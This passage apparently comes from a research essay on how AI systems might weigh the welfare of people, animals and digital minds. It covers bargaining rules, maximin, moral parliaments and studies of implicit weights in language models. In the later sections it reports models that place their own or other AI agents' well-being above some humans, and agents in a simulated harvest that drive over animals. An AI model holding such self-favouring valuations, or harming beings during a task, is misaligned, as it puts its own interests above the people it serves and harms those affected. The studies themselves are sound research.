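Here uᵢ is party i's welfare under an option, dᵢ is its welfare at the disagreement point, and the weight wᵢ is now an exponent. The rule excludes options that leave anyone worse off than at the disagreement point. If both groups get nothing without an agreement, the product for the budget is x^0.6 × (100 − x)^0.4, which is highest at x = 60, so the group with 40% of the weight gets 40% of the budget. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the split is 51 to 49, so a small error in the weights changes the split only slightly.

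Maximising this product is the same as maximising the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Raising a group's gain from 1 unit to 2 therefore counts as much as raising it from 50 to 100. An ordinary sum would also split the budget 60 to 40 if each group's welfare rose with the logarithm of what it received. Money probably has strongly diminishing returns for most people. Adding gives extreme results mainly when later units do as much good as the first, as they might for digital minds that can always spend more on running time.

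The product also reduces the effect of in-group weight. In the running example, a system that uses a sum with weights of 1 for members, 0.1 for outsiders and 0 for hens always chooses plan A. If the system faced this choice many times and could alternate, Nash's rule with the same weights would have it choose plan A about 37% of the time and plan B about 63%.

With equal weights, Nash's rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists:

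- No available option is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.
- Multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes nothing.

The last condition removes a large part of the dispute. Suppose 1,000 people and one digital mind share a budget, and the mind gets 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit as a person does. A rule that maximises total welfare gives the mind the whole budget. Nash's rule with equal exponents gives it 1/1,001 of the budget, because its greater efficiency cancels out. A hen's welfare range cancels out too, unless the designer reintroduces it by giving hens an exponent of 0.332 on the grounds that they feel less.

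The number of copies still affects the product. A million copies with an exponent of 1 each would get 99.9% of a budget shared with 1,000 people. However, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, point out that splitting one party into two identical ones, each with half the exponent, does not change the outcome. A rule that gives each lineage of copies one share therefore fits easily into the product, once someone has decided what counts as a lineage.

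Nash's rule can give poor results because it ignores scale. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of an item worth $100 to one person and $50 to another. Giving it to the first person seems reasonable, but Nash's rule treats the case as if both valued it at $50. The result is worse when the stakes are illness and mild discomfort. In the earlier choice between treating 100 sick members and slightly cooling a building for 1,000 people, adding up favors the treatment by 80 to 50. If the system may use a lottery, and neither plan goes ahead without agreement, Nash's rule with equal exponents gives the treatment a 4% chance.

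### What the parties can fall back on

Under Nash's rule, each group in the budget example gets what it could have had without an agreement, and the groups divide the rest in proportion to their exponents. A better fallback can therefore do the work of a higher weight:

| First group's fallback | Second group's fallback | Split with exponents 0.6 and 0.4 | Split with equal exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
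| 0 | 0 | 60 to 40 | 50 to 50 |
| 20 | 0 | 68 to 32 | 60 to 40 |
| 50 | 0 | 80 to 20 | 75 to 25 |
| 0 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 25 to 75 |

With equal exponents, a fallback of 20 units gives the first group 60 units, the same amount it got earlier from a higher exponent. A designer could therefore announce equal weights and still favour the owners by giving them a higher fallback. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers have to specify each party's fallback and usually leave it implicit.

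Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that a party with little to gain from agreement has a stronger position. A landlord with ten flats, for example, can wait longer for a better offer than a family that has to move out on Friday. If the designer takes the disagreement point from the world as it is, the bargain will reproduce much of the existing distribution of power. Hens do worst because they cannot refuse a deal, so they get nothing unless someone speaks for them.

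Once the hens have a representative, though, even a tiny weight protects them. Suppose a trustee bargains for the hens, and no plan goes ahead without agreement. Plan B leaves each hen 0.1 worse off, so it is not eligible on its own. People would have to offer the hens something in return, such as choosing plan C, which gives each hen 0.5, once for every five times they chose plan B. They would have to offer at least that much even if a hen's exponent were one millionth, a weight at which a sum would in effect ignore the hens. Bargaining therefore makes the dispute over how much hens count less important, and the dispute over whether they have standing more important.

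This protection is also a serious drawback. Hardly any policy leaves all 8 billion people at least as well off as before, and a single person who would lose slightly could block a policy. The designer could set a lower disagreement point, such as a decent minimum for each party, so that a small loss no longer gives anyone a veto. But someone then has to decide what each being is entitled to if nobody agrees, which is close to the original question about weights.

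### Putting the worst off first

The maximin rule chooses the option under which the worst-off party does best. The philosopher John Rawls made it famous as a principle for a society's basic institutions. In the budget example, it gives each group 50 units, whatever their weights. In the running example, if only people count, it chooses plan B, because the worst-off person gets 0.2 instead of 0. Nobody can win by making a million contented copies, because the number of parties doesn't affect the result.

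The egalitarian solution, a related rule from bargaining theory, maximises the smallest gain over the disagreement point. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* compares these rules when two parties share a pie and one has diminishing returns, with welfare equal to the square root of its share. The other party gets about 62% of the pie under the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, about 67% under Nash's rule and 75% under a plain sum. These differences are smaller than the difference between 60% and everything, so the choice of rule matters less when at least one party has diminishing returns.

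Maximin also has extreme results. Suppose the worst-off hen is at −0.9, and the system can raise her to −0.89 by bringing every other hen and every person down to −0.88. Under maximin, it should do so. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, argued that the rule leads to absurd decisions, and this would surely be one. Maximin is also easy to manipulate, because anyone who created a single wretched mind could make the system give that mind priority over all others. If the system compares levels of welfare across species, animals that can feel very little may always count as worse off than people, a result Kagan found absurd in the case of mice.

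A narrower use, for judgements about harmful content, is more attractive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest selecting raters whom the harm would affect most or, where raters disagree strongly, giving all the weight to whoever objects most. This protects a minority from insults that most raters overlook. The rule still requires a way to compare objections, and someone has to decide which harms are serious enough for it to apply.

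### How averages treat minorities

Averaging is a form of adding, and it can leave a minority with less influence than its size suggests. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should save. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million answers from 1.3 million people to estimate how much each person cared about features of the choice, such as the ages of those at risk. It then averaged these estimates to get one set of values for the car.

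Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined this method with a model of two groups whose members agree among themselves. The model represents each group's values as an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the arrows shows how much the groups disagree. The more they disagree, the smaller the share of disputes the minority wins. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of its disputes with the majority when the arrows are at right angles, about 13% at 150 degrees and about 4% at 170 degrees. This happens because arrows pointing in nearly opposite directions partly cancel when added, leaving a sum that points close to the majority's direction.

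These figures assume honest answers. If people misreport their values, the majority can always exaggerate enough to cancel the minority's influence. When each group reports one set of values and neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Its members do not need to coordinate, since each has the same reason to exaggerate. Taking the median of each number instead of the average removes the individual's incentive to lie, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

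If every decision gives 700 people one unit of welfare and takes one from the same 300, the 300 have a reasonable complaint. A utilitarian may not see a problem, because siding with the majority maximises welfare each time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested rules that share influence over a series of decisions, using models built from the Moral Machine data. Over 100 rounds, the five proportional rules produced much less inequality than approval voting or a single model of everyone's answers, and they raised satisfaction at the 25th percentile. This is good evidence that a system can treat minorities better without changing anyone's weight, at least when it makes many decisions of similar importance.

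### A parliament that expects a lottery

Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows that person's values. A minority of 30% then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie about their values. The prospect of a lottery can help even if nobody holds one, though most people would not want to leave a major decision to chance.

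*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, whose delegates represent moral views in proportion to their plausibility. In this version, the delegates bargain and vote as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. Under ordinary voting, a 51% majority could ignore everyone else. A majority that expects a lottery believes it has a 49% chance of losing, so it has a strong reason to offer the minority a compromise.

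The same procedure works for delegates who represent people. In the budget example, the first group would expect 60 units on average from the lottery and the second would expect 40, so neither would accept less. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that Nash's rule gives the same result as the lottery when there are two options and each party's fallback is the option that is worse for that party. Oddly, though, splitting the budget 60 to 40 and tossing a weighted coin for all of it are equally good under Nash's rule, while people who want to split a budget would rarely be as happy with the coin.

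Delegates can also trade votes, which restores some sensitivity to strength of feeling. The 100 sick members could give up their influence over parks and roads in return for treatment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this depends on how the agenda is arranged. Suppose two parties each care greatly about a different issue and slightly about the other's. If they settle the issues separately, each may be decided by a coin toss under Nash's rule, but if they bargain over both together, each party can get the outcome it wants on the issue it cares about most.

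Newberry and Ord acknowledge that separate votes can lead to Condorcet's paradox. A single vote on everything would avoid this, but nobody could work out what the result would be. Their parliament does not require comparing how strongly different parties feel, but it does not settle the dispute over how many delegates a hen or a copied mind should have.

### The random-dictator objection

A lottery that protects a harmless minority can also give great power to a malicious one. Thomas Cederborg raises this objection to a parliamentary version of CEV in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else deserves terrible punishment. Since all the delegates expect a lottery, the others have to take seriously the small chance that a fanatic will win, so they vote for a lesser punishment to avoid the worst one.

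Yudkowsky illustrates the objection with figures in a 2023 note on the Arbital page about CEV. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the other people and nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

For the 99%, the lottery is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up everything to avoid it, and the fanatics could take the entire future. Yudkowsky accepts this as more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the baseline.

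The fanatics can do damage without reaching a threshold. If they made up 0.5% of the population, the lottery would be worth 0.495 to the others, so the fanatics could demand about half of what everyone else might have had. A superintelligence could probably devise something much worse than this hell. If that were a million times as bad as heaven is good, one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would be enough to reach the threshold. Rules against bluffing would not help, because the fanatics are sincere.

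Changing the baseline shifts power to someone else. If nothing happens without agreement, the fanatics can no longer threaten anyone with hell, but people who like the status quo can block almost any change. If delegates expect an ordinary majority vote, Cederborg warns, any solid majority can do whatever it likes to everyone else. The second danger seems the worse of the two in a system that nobody can later overrule, so the baseline in which nothing happens is probably the safest of the three, even though it favours people who are already comfortable.

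### Excluding some preferences

Cederborg's own remedy is for the system to ignore any preference about a person unless the preference expresses concern for her well-being or she approves of counting it. The fanatics could still influence other decisions, but they could no longer threaten people with punishment. The rule protects only people whom the system consults, so a wish to torture newly created minds could still count unless the rule also protected them.

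Harsanyi excluded only malicious preferences. Ronald Dworkin went further and objected to counting any preferences about what other people should get, even kind ones. Suppose a treatment would be worth 1 unit to a popular woman and 2 units to a man with no friends. If ten of her friends each have a preference worth 0.2 units that she get it, her total is 3 and his is 2, although he would benefit twice as much. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* draws a useful distinction between her friends' happiness and their wishes. If they become happier because she is well, their happiness is a further benefit and should count. If they only want her to be well, counting their wish counts her gain again.

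In a sum, excluding a preference has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. But the exclusion covers only one kind of preference, whoever holds it, and the person keeps full weight in everything else. A sadist's toothache, for example, still counts as much as anyone else's. This is quite different from giving outsiders a weight of zero because they are outsiders, though the difference shrinks for people who care mostly about others. A campaigner who would give up all her own comforts to free caged hens loses most of her influence under Dworkin's rule, and if only humans have standing, the hens lose her support. A designer who adopts Dworkin's rule therefore has a stronger reason to count hens' welfare directly. Harsanyi's and Cederborg's rules would both let the campaigner's concern count.

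In a bargain, excluding a threat is also more effective than reducing the weight of whoever makes it. If the fanatics' chance in the lottery falls to a tenth of what it was, they can regain their power by threatening a hell ten times as bad, whereas excluding their wish to punish removes that power altogether.

It is hard to decide which wishes to exclude. A murdered woman's family may want her killer in prison, but under Cederborg's rule the system would have to ignore this wish unless the killer approved. The family could argue that prison protects others, but then their wish would count only as concern for possible victims. Fanatics may regard eternal punishment as justice and deny feeling any malice. Excluding sadistic wishes therefore settles how much weight a sadist should get only among people who already agree on what sadism is.

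### Everyone's values as a target for AI

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) proposes that AGI should reflect everyone's values, including those of minorities that an ordinary vote would ignore. One way to do this is to have people rate possible futures, then use Nash's rule to choose among them. John presents this kind of target partly as a hedge against moral error. If some futures are astronomically more valuable than others, giving everyone a say makes it more likely that at least some resources go towards the best ones, which a single ruler with the wrong moral theory could miss entirely.

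The proposal works best when people want different things that are compatible. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* models two parties who each start with half of what they want, and who can both get all of it if they turn out to care about entirely separate parts of what they are dividing. Someone who wants life to spread through space and someone who wants no more animal suffering might agree to spread plants. But they could not reach this compromise if the first person cared specifically about wild animals living as they do now.

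The result also depends heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose a woman who cares about suffering everywhere would gain 1 unit from future A and 3 from future B, compared with the present course of events. Her neighbour cares only about his own town and would gain 8 from A and 4 from B. Nash's rule chooses B by 12 to 8. Now suppose the designer measures gains from the worst possible outcome, which is 1,000 units below the present course for her and 2 below it for him. Future A wins by 10,010 to 6,018. Because she cares about suffering everywhere, the worst outcome is so bad for her that the difference between A and B is tiny in comparison, and she loses influence. Ratings from 1 to 10 would avoid figures like 1,000, but people would still have to know what a rating of 1 stands for.

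### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to agree on norms for each role an AI system plays, which would avoid much of this because no single system would have to weigh everybody's preferences. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user within limits that protect others. People can accept a speed limit for different reasons, without first agreeing on how much risk to a pedestrian is acceptable to save a passenger a few minutes.

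Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give practical reasons for this approach. They argue that working out and satisfying humanity's combined preferences would require an impossible amount of computation, and that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent planner has an incentive to do so, because companies answer to investors and governments. People who disagree can each use their own AI system when it hardly affects outsiders. If a system seriously affects outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that the parties will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They suggest that a system could also follow norms that people would agree to if they bargained.

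Role norms ease disputes about loyalty, because an assistant can serve its owner without anyone claiming that the owner's welfare matters more. They also remove the need to calculate a weight for every decision. But whoever writes the norms still has to make trade-offs. Setting a speed limit of 30 instead of 50 gives more weight to pedestrians and less to passengers, even if no one states the weights.

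Deciding what makes an agreement fair raises earlier problems again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss the view that an agreement is fair if everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position. This view requires choosing a disagreement point. They prefer the more demanding standard that norms be justifiable to each stakeholder on grounds none could reasonably reject. A hen cannot reject anything, so how well the norms protect her interests depends on whether she counts as a stakeholder and who argues for her. Norms also give less guidance when a system's role is to make broad choices for everyone. People could agree that the system choosing among plans A, B and C must be honest and obey the law, but they would still have to tell it whose gains count.

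## The weights that people and current AI models show

Many people have told researchers whether they would save a pig or a person, and their answers imply weights, even though few people have ever put a number on a pig's life. Since 2025, researchers have derived weights from language models' answers in the same way. A system that learns its values from people, or from text they wrote, will probably start with similar weights unless its developers change them.

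### How people weigh lives

The largest study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), reports 40 million decisions about self-driving cars, made in ten languages by millions of people in 233 countries and territories. According to MIT News, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over other animals, many people over a few, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included many in Asia.

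The format of the question influenced these answers. A user who saw a man on one side and a woman on the other had to choose which one to save. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) let people say that the car should treat both alike, and the great majority did, whether the two differed in gender, age or status. A developer who trained a car on the original data could therefore give it a bias that most people reject when they have the option.

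Adults very strongly prefer saving humans to saving animals. Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs. Almost all the adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs or pigs, which implies that they gave a pig's life less than a hundredth of the weight of a human's. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs over one human, which implies that they gave a pig's life more than a tenth of the weight of a human's.

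The difference is large enough to change the choice between plans B and C in the running example. Plan B wins by 190 to 50 if each hen has a weight of a hundredth, but plan C wins by 500 to 100 if each has a weight of a tenth. This assumes that people would give hens about the same weight as pigs, and that a weight for saving lives also applies to comfort and pain. The second assumption is doubtful. A person usually has more years left than a pig and more friends who would grieve, so someone could always save the person and still think that an hour of the same pain is equally bad for both.

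*The moral standing of animals* (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019) found that beliefs about intelligence and sentience explain only part of why people value some species less than others. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) examined whether people favour humans for their mental capacities or for their species, in six studies with 2,217 participants. In one set of dilemmas, participants had to give a life-saving medicine to a human or a chimpanzee, and they favoured the human even when the chimpanzee had the higher cognitive capacity. They also thought mental capacity mattered more when comparing animals than when comparing humans.

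Many participants also thought that every individual should favour its own species. Caviola and colleagues distinguish this from the view, held by some participants, that humans are worth more in an absolute sense. Someone who holds the first view believes that humans have an agent-relative reason to favour humans, which an AI system would not share. If a system turned that person's answers into a low weight for hens, it would be assuming a view about the worth of hens that the person may not hold.

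A single weight also doesn't capture the difference between harming and helping. Caviola and colleagues (2020) discuss the view that it is permissible to kill one chicken to save five, but wrong to kill one person to save five. Their participants were more willing to harm a few animals to save a larger number of animals than to do the same with humans. In a weighted sum that gives humans a weight of 1 and chickens 0.01, killing one to save five is the better choice in both cases.

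Opinion about AI systems is more divided. The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality, and Sentience survey questioned 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on creating it. These positions are compatible, since someone who thinks a sentient program would have claims on us has a good reason not to build one. But these answers don't show how much weight respondents would give such a program relative to a person.

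A system that copied present adult values would thus give animals very little weight and treat people fairly equally, at least if its developers asked the question as Bigman and Gray did. Whether people would keep these values after reflection depends partly on why adults differ from children. If adults have learned relevant facts about humans and pigs, their preference for humans should mostly survive, but it might not if they have simply absorbed the customs of a society that eats pigs. None of these studies gave participants years to think or detailed knowledge of how farmed animals live, so they don't refute the argument that people would protect animals after reflection.

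### Exchange rates between lives in language models

A language model asked directly whether some nationalities matter more than others will usually deny it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for implicit weights by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Their method has four steps:

1. Describe outcomes that differ in kind and quantity, such as saving a given number of people from a given country.
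2. Show the model two outcomes at a time and ask which state of the world it prefers, several times and in both orders.
3. Fit a utility to each outcome. Because models do not always give the same answer, each utility is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance that the model prefers x to y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)). Here Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability, which is 50% when the means are equal.
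4. For each kind of outcome, fit a curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. The exchange rate between two kinds comes from the quantities at which their utilities are equal.

Suppose two countries have a = 1, and b is 2.3 higher for the first. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, saving ten people from the second country has the same utility as saving one from the first. These rates differ from the weights in a sum, because on a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to two adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

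Choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. They also ranked Chinese lives above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. In a separate experiment measured in years of healthy life, the model's choices placed its own well-being above a middle-class American's, and other AI agents' well-being above that of some humans. Across 23 models, choices became more consistent as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also had more similar utilities, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text.

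The blogger Arctotherium, in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, used a similar method on models from 2025 and found large differences by race. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving white people from terminal illness an eighth as much as saving black people and an eighteenth as much as saving South Asians. GPT-5 valued all the non-white groups almost equally and white people a twentieth as much, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. Every model preferred saving women to saving men, with a ratio of 4.35 to 1 for GPT-5 Mini. Only Grok 4 Fast was close to equal weight across race and sex. Arctotherium suspects that its developer, xAI, intended this and doubts that the other companies would endorse the rates their models produced.

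### How much the wording changes

In the original experiments, each option was a piece of news that didn't say what would happen to the people in the other option. A critic reran the experiments with the released code and rewrote each option to say that one group is saved and the other dies. GPT-4o's rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and its rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

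A plausible explanation is that news of someone recovering from malaria in the United States also suggests that the disease may be spreading there, whereas the same news from Nigeria, where malaria is common, is simply good. A reader who valued both lives equally could therefore still prefer the headline about Nigeria. Mazeika replied that the questions were meant to compare states of the world relative to a baseline, and agreed that they should have been clearer about whether the options excluded each other. He added that the rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. The ten-to-one figure is therefore a poor estimate of how GPT-4o would trade lives in a real decision, though rewriting the questions did not remove the bias entirely.

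A model's answer can also depend on the task it is given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 50 outcomes in five settings: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video script and a bare question. The models ranked the outcomes in much the same order across settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, and still put saving a life above receiving money, for example. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. In the school essay, Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for deaths in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings.

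In the example, plan A beats plan B only if outsiders have less than a third of a member's weight. A model that gave outsiders a weight of 0.5 in one setting and 0.2 in another would choose plan B in the first and plan A in the second. A developer who tested only the first would think the model treated outsiders acceptably.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect a model's work. They fitted utilities over countries, religions, animal species and policies for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Judges who did not know the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome only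 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, which shows that they could detect differences in effort.

This is good evidence that a model will not write a worse essay because the prize goes to a country it ranks low. It is less reassuring for a system that allocates resources, because that system has to choose between outcomes. Asking a model to pick plan A, B or C is almost the same kind of question as the questions used to measure its utilities.

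### Tests on animals

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models 1,003 statements, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist, meaning biased against animals, but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified 49% of the statements about fur as wrong and 28% of those about meat, roughly in line with Western custom.

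Jotautaitė and colleagues also compared seven models with people. On a questionnaire where 7 is the most speciesist score, a sample of 1,122 Americans averaged about 3.6, and the models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always saved one human over 100 dogs or pigs, and favoured humans even more strongly than adults had. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal cognitive capacities, every model was indifferent between them, and five of the seven favoured a chimpanzee with higher capacities. People had favoured the human in both cases. The models may therefore be weighting by mental capacity, somewhat as Kagan proposes, and assuming that the humans in the boats have more of it. They may also have treated capacity as important because the question mentioned it.

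Tests that give a model a task produce different results. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book an outing for a customer who had not mentioned animals. In one of the 13 scenarios, the customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the choices include a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral. An agent that picked at random would avoid harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models did much worse, with GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 19%.

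The harmful option was always the closest match to the request, so an assistant that tried only to please the customer would choose it. Scores below chance therefore suggest that the models gave animals little weight by default, but they don't show that the models favored harming them. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places, scores rose by 48 percentage points on average, and Opus 4.8 reached 94%. The models also did better on activities whose effects on animals get more public attention, so the weight they give an animal seems to depend partly on how much people have written about the activity. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time.

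Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026), in *HarvestBench*, measured what models would pay to spare an animal. Each of nine models drove tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it at no cost or go around it, usually for 2 units of fuel out of about 200. One version of the instructions said that the team would be scored on its crops, its teamwork and its morality, without defining morality. Another left morality out. The table gives the share of encounters in which the model drove over the animal:

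| Model | Morality scored | Morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17.8% of the animals when the instructions mentioned morality, but its other run was not comparable. All nine models almost always avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so the animal deaths were not driving errors. The six models at the top of the table reasoned before answering. They evidently considered animals morally relevant, but mostly ignored them unless the instructions mentioned morality.

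When the instructions included four lines on how the tractor worked, none of which mentioned animals, the rate at which Sonnet 5 killed animals rose from about 3% to 18%, and Gemini's rose from about 4% to 39%. Sonnet 5's rate also rose from 17% to 38.7% as the fuel needed to go around an animal increased from 1 unit to 8, so it behaved as if an animal's life had a limited value. GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% of animals when going around took 8 units, which is closer to following a rule against killing them.

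Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property. If so, the pig's apparent weight partly reflects concern for the farmer. The setting was obviously a game, and the models were told that the tractor would flatten animals "for free", so the rates may overstate how often they would drive over animals with a real tractor.

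Other tests grade what models write about animals. *Road to AnimalHarmBench* (Kaņepājs and Li, 2025) describes the first standard test of whether a model's answers risk harming animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a later benchmark that grades answers on 13 points, including whether they give priority to severe harms and to larger numbers of animals. In *MORU*, a test of moral reasoning and compassion, GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 84.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 67.6%. But GPT-5.2 scored well below chance in the travel test. A model can write thoughtfully about animals and still book an activity that harms them, so written answers alone are weak evidence of the weight a model will use when it acts.

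### Weights that nobody chose

Rates such as ten American lives for one Japanese life probably come from both the text a model learns from and the later training that shapes its answers, and it is unlikely that anyone at OpenAI chose them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later training depends on people who compare answers. For a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, these were about 40 contractors, mostly living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Companies now also use AI models to grade answers against written principles, which gives more influence to whoever writes the principles and to the grading model's existing values.

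The training data usually record which answer a rater preferred, but not who the rater was, what quality she was judging or how much she cared. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context. It proves that standard preference learning combines preferences across these hidden differences as a Borda count does, ranking each answer by how often it beats the alternatives.

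The method gives each answer a single score and adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded comparisons as well as possible. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict the same number of wins for each answer as it actually had. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their actual wins.

Suppose 100 people rate three replies to a request for a joke. Reply X mocks a disability, reply Y is a joke about the weather, and reply Z contains no joke. Seventy raters enjoy both jokes but find X slightly funnier. The other thirty have the disability or love someone who does, and X hurts them badly. In a Borda count with three options, each rater gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second.

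| | Each of 70 raters | Each of 30 raters | Total welfare | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply X | +0.3 | −0.8 | −3 | 140 |
| Reply Y | +0.2 | +0.2 | 20 | 130 |
| Reply Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

A model trained on these comparisons learns to prefer X, the reply with the lowest total welfare. If X hurt the minority ten times as much, its total welfare would drop to −219, but it would still get 140 points, because raters can't rank a reply lower than last.

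A Borda count can reflect strength of feeling by accident. If the groups were 60 and 40, a majority would still prefer X to Y, but Y would win by 140 points to 120 because the minority ranks Z between Y and X, so each of its members gives Y two more points than X. Without Z, X would win. The weight of the minority's objection depends on which other replies the developer happened to include.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Reply X would then have a wide range, so the developer would know that people disagree about it. But the developer could not tell from comparisons alone whether the thirty raters found X mildly tasteless or deeply hurtful. The developer would have to ask them, and would then need a way to compare their answers with those of the other seventy.

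Developers can also change a model's preferences deliberately. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations outside the training. Using such an assembly makes it more explicit whose values count, but an assembly of US citizens leaves out animals and citizens of other countries.

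### What developers' written rules say

Developers' documents mostly state whose instructions a model should follow, not whose welfare counts. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 distinguishes Claude's "principals", whose instructions Claude acts on, from other people, whose interests it should still consider. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. If Claude negotiates for a user, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent that party's interests, which is close to a defence lawyer's duty to a client.

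The constitution also lists the welfare of non-human beings among the many things Claude should weigh, and treats Claude's own moral status as uncertain. It assigns no numbers to any of these.

OpenAI's Model Spec also ranks instructions, placing the company's own rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. One of its goals is to prevent serious harm to "users or others", but it does not specify whether "others" includes animals such as hens. Under the 2025 text, models should not act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to, so a model that followed it would not start maximising aggregate welfare on its own initiative. Models also should not confidently claim to be conscious or to lack consciousness. This rule covers what a model says about itself and does not settle whether its interests count.

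Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The draft gives humans priority in deciding what happens, but it does not necessarily give their welfare extra weight. A model could let people switch it off at any time and still count a hen's pain in full when advising them. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training at the time of publication, so the draft cannot explain how any existing model behaves.

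When a document tells a model to weigh something but doesn't specify how much, the model's training and prompt determine the weight. Anthropic tells Claude to consider animals, and Opus 4.8 was the best of the ten models in the travel test, but it still booked a harmful outing about a third of the time. Adding a paragraph about the travel company's values to the prompt reduced that to about one time in seventeen. For many decisions about animals, the business that writes the prompt may have more influence over how much weight the animals get than the company that wrote the rules.

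## Wrong weights in a powerful maximiser

A chatbot that gives animals too little weight may recommend a bullfight, but its user can decline. A system that runs farms, budgets and power stations, and always chooses the option that scores highest under its weights, acts on the same error without asking anyone. It can also search for options that no adviser would have thought of.

### What an error costs

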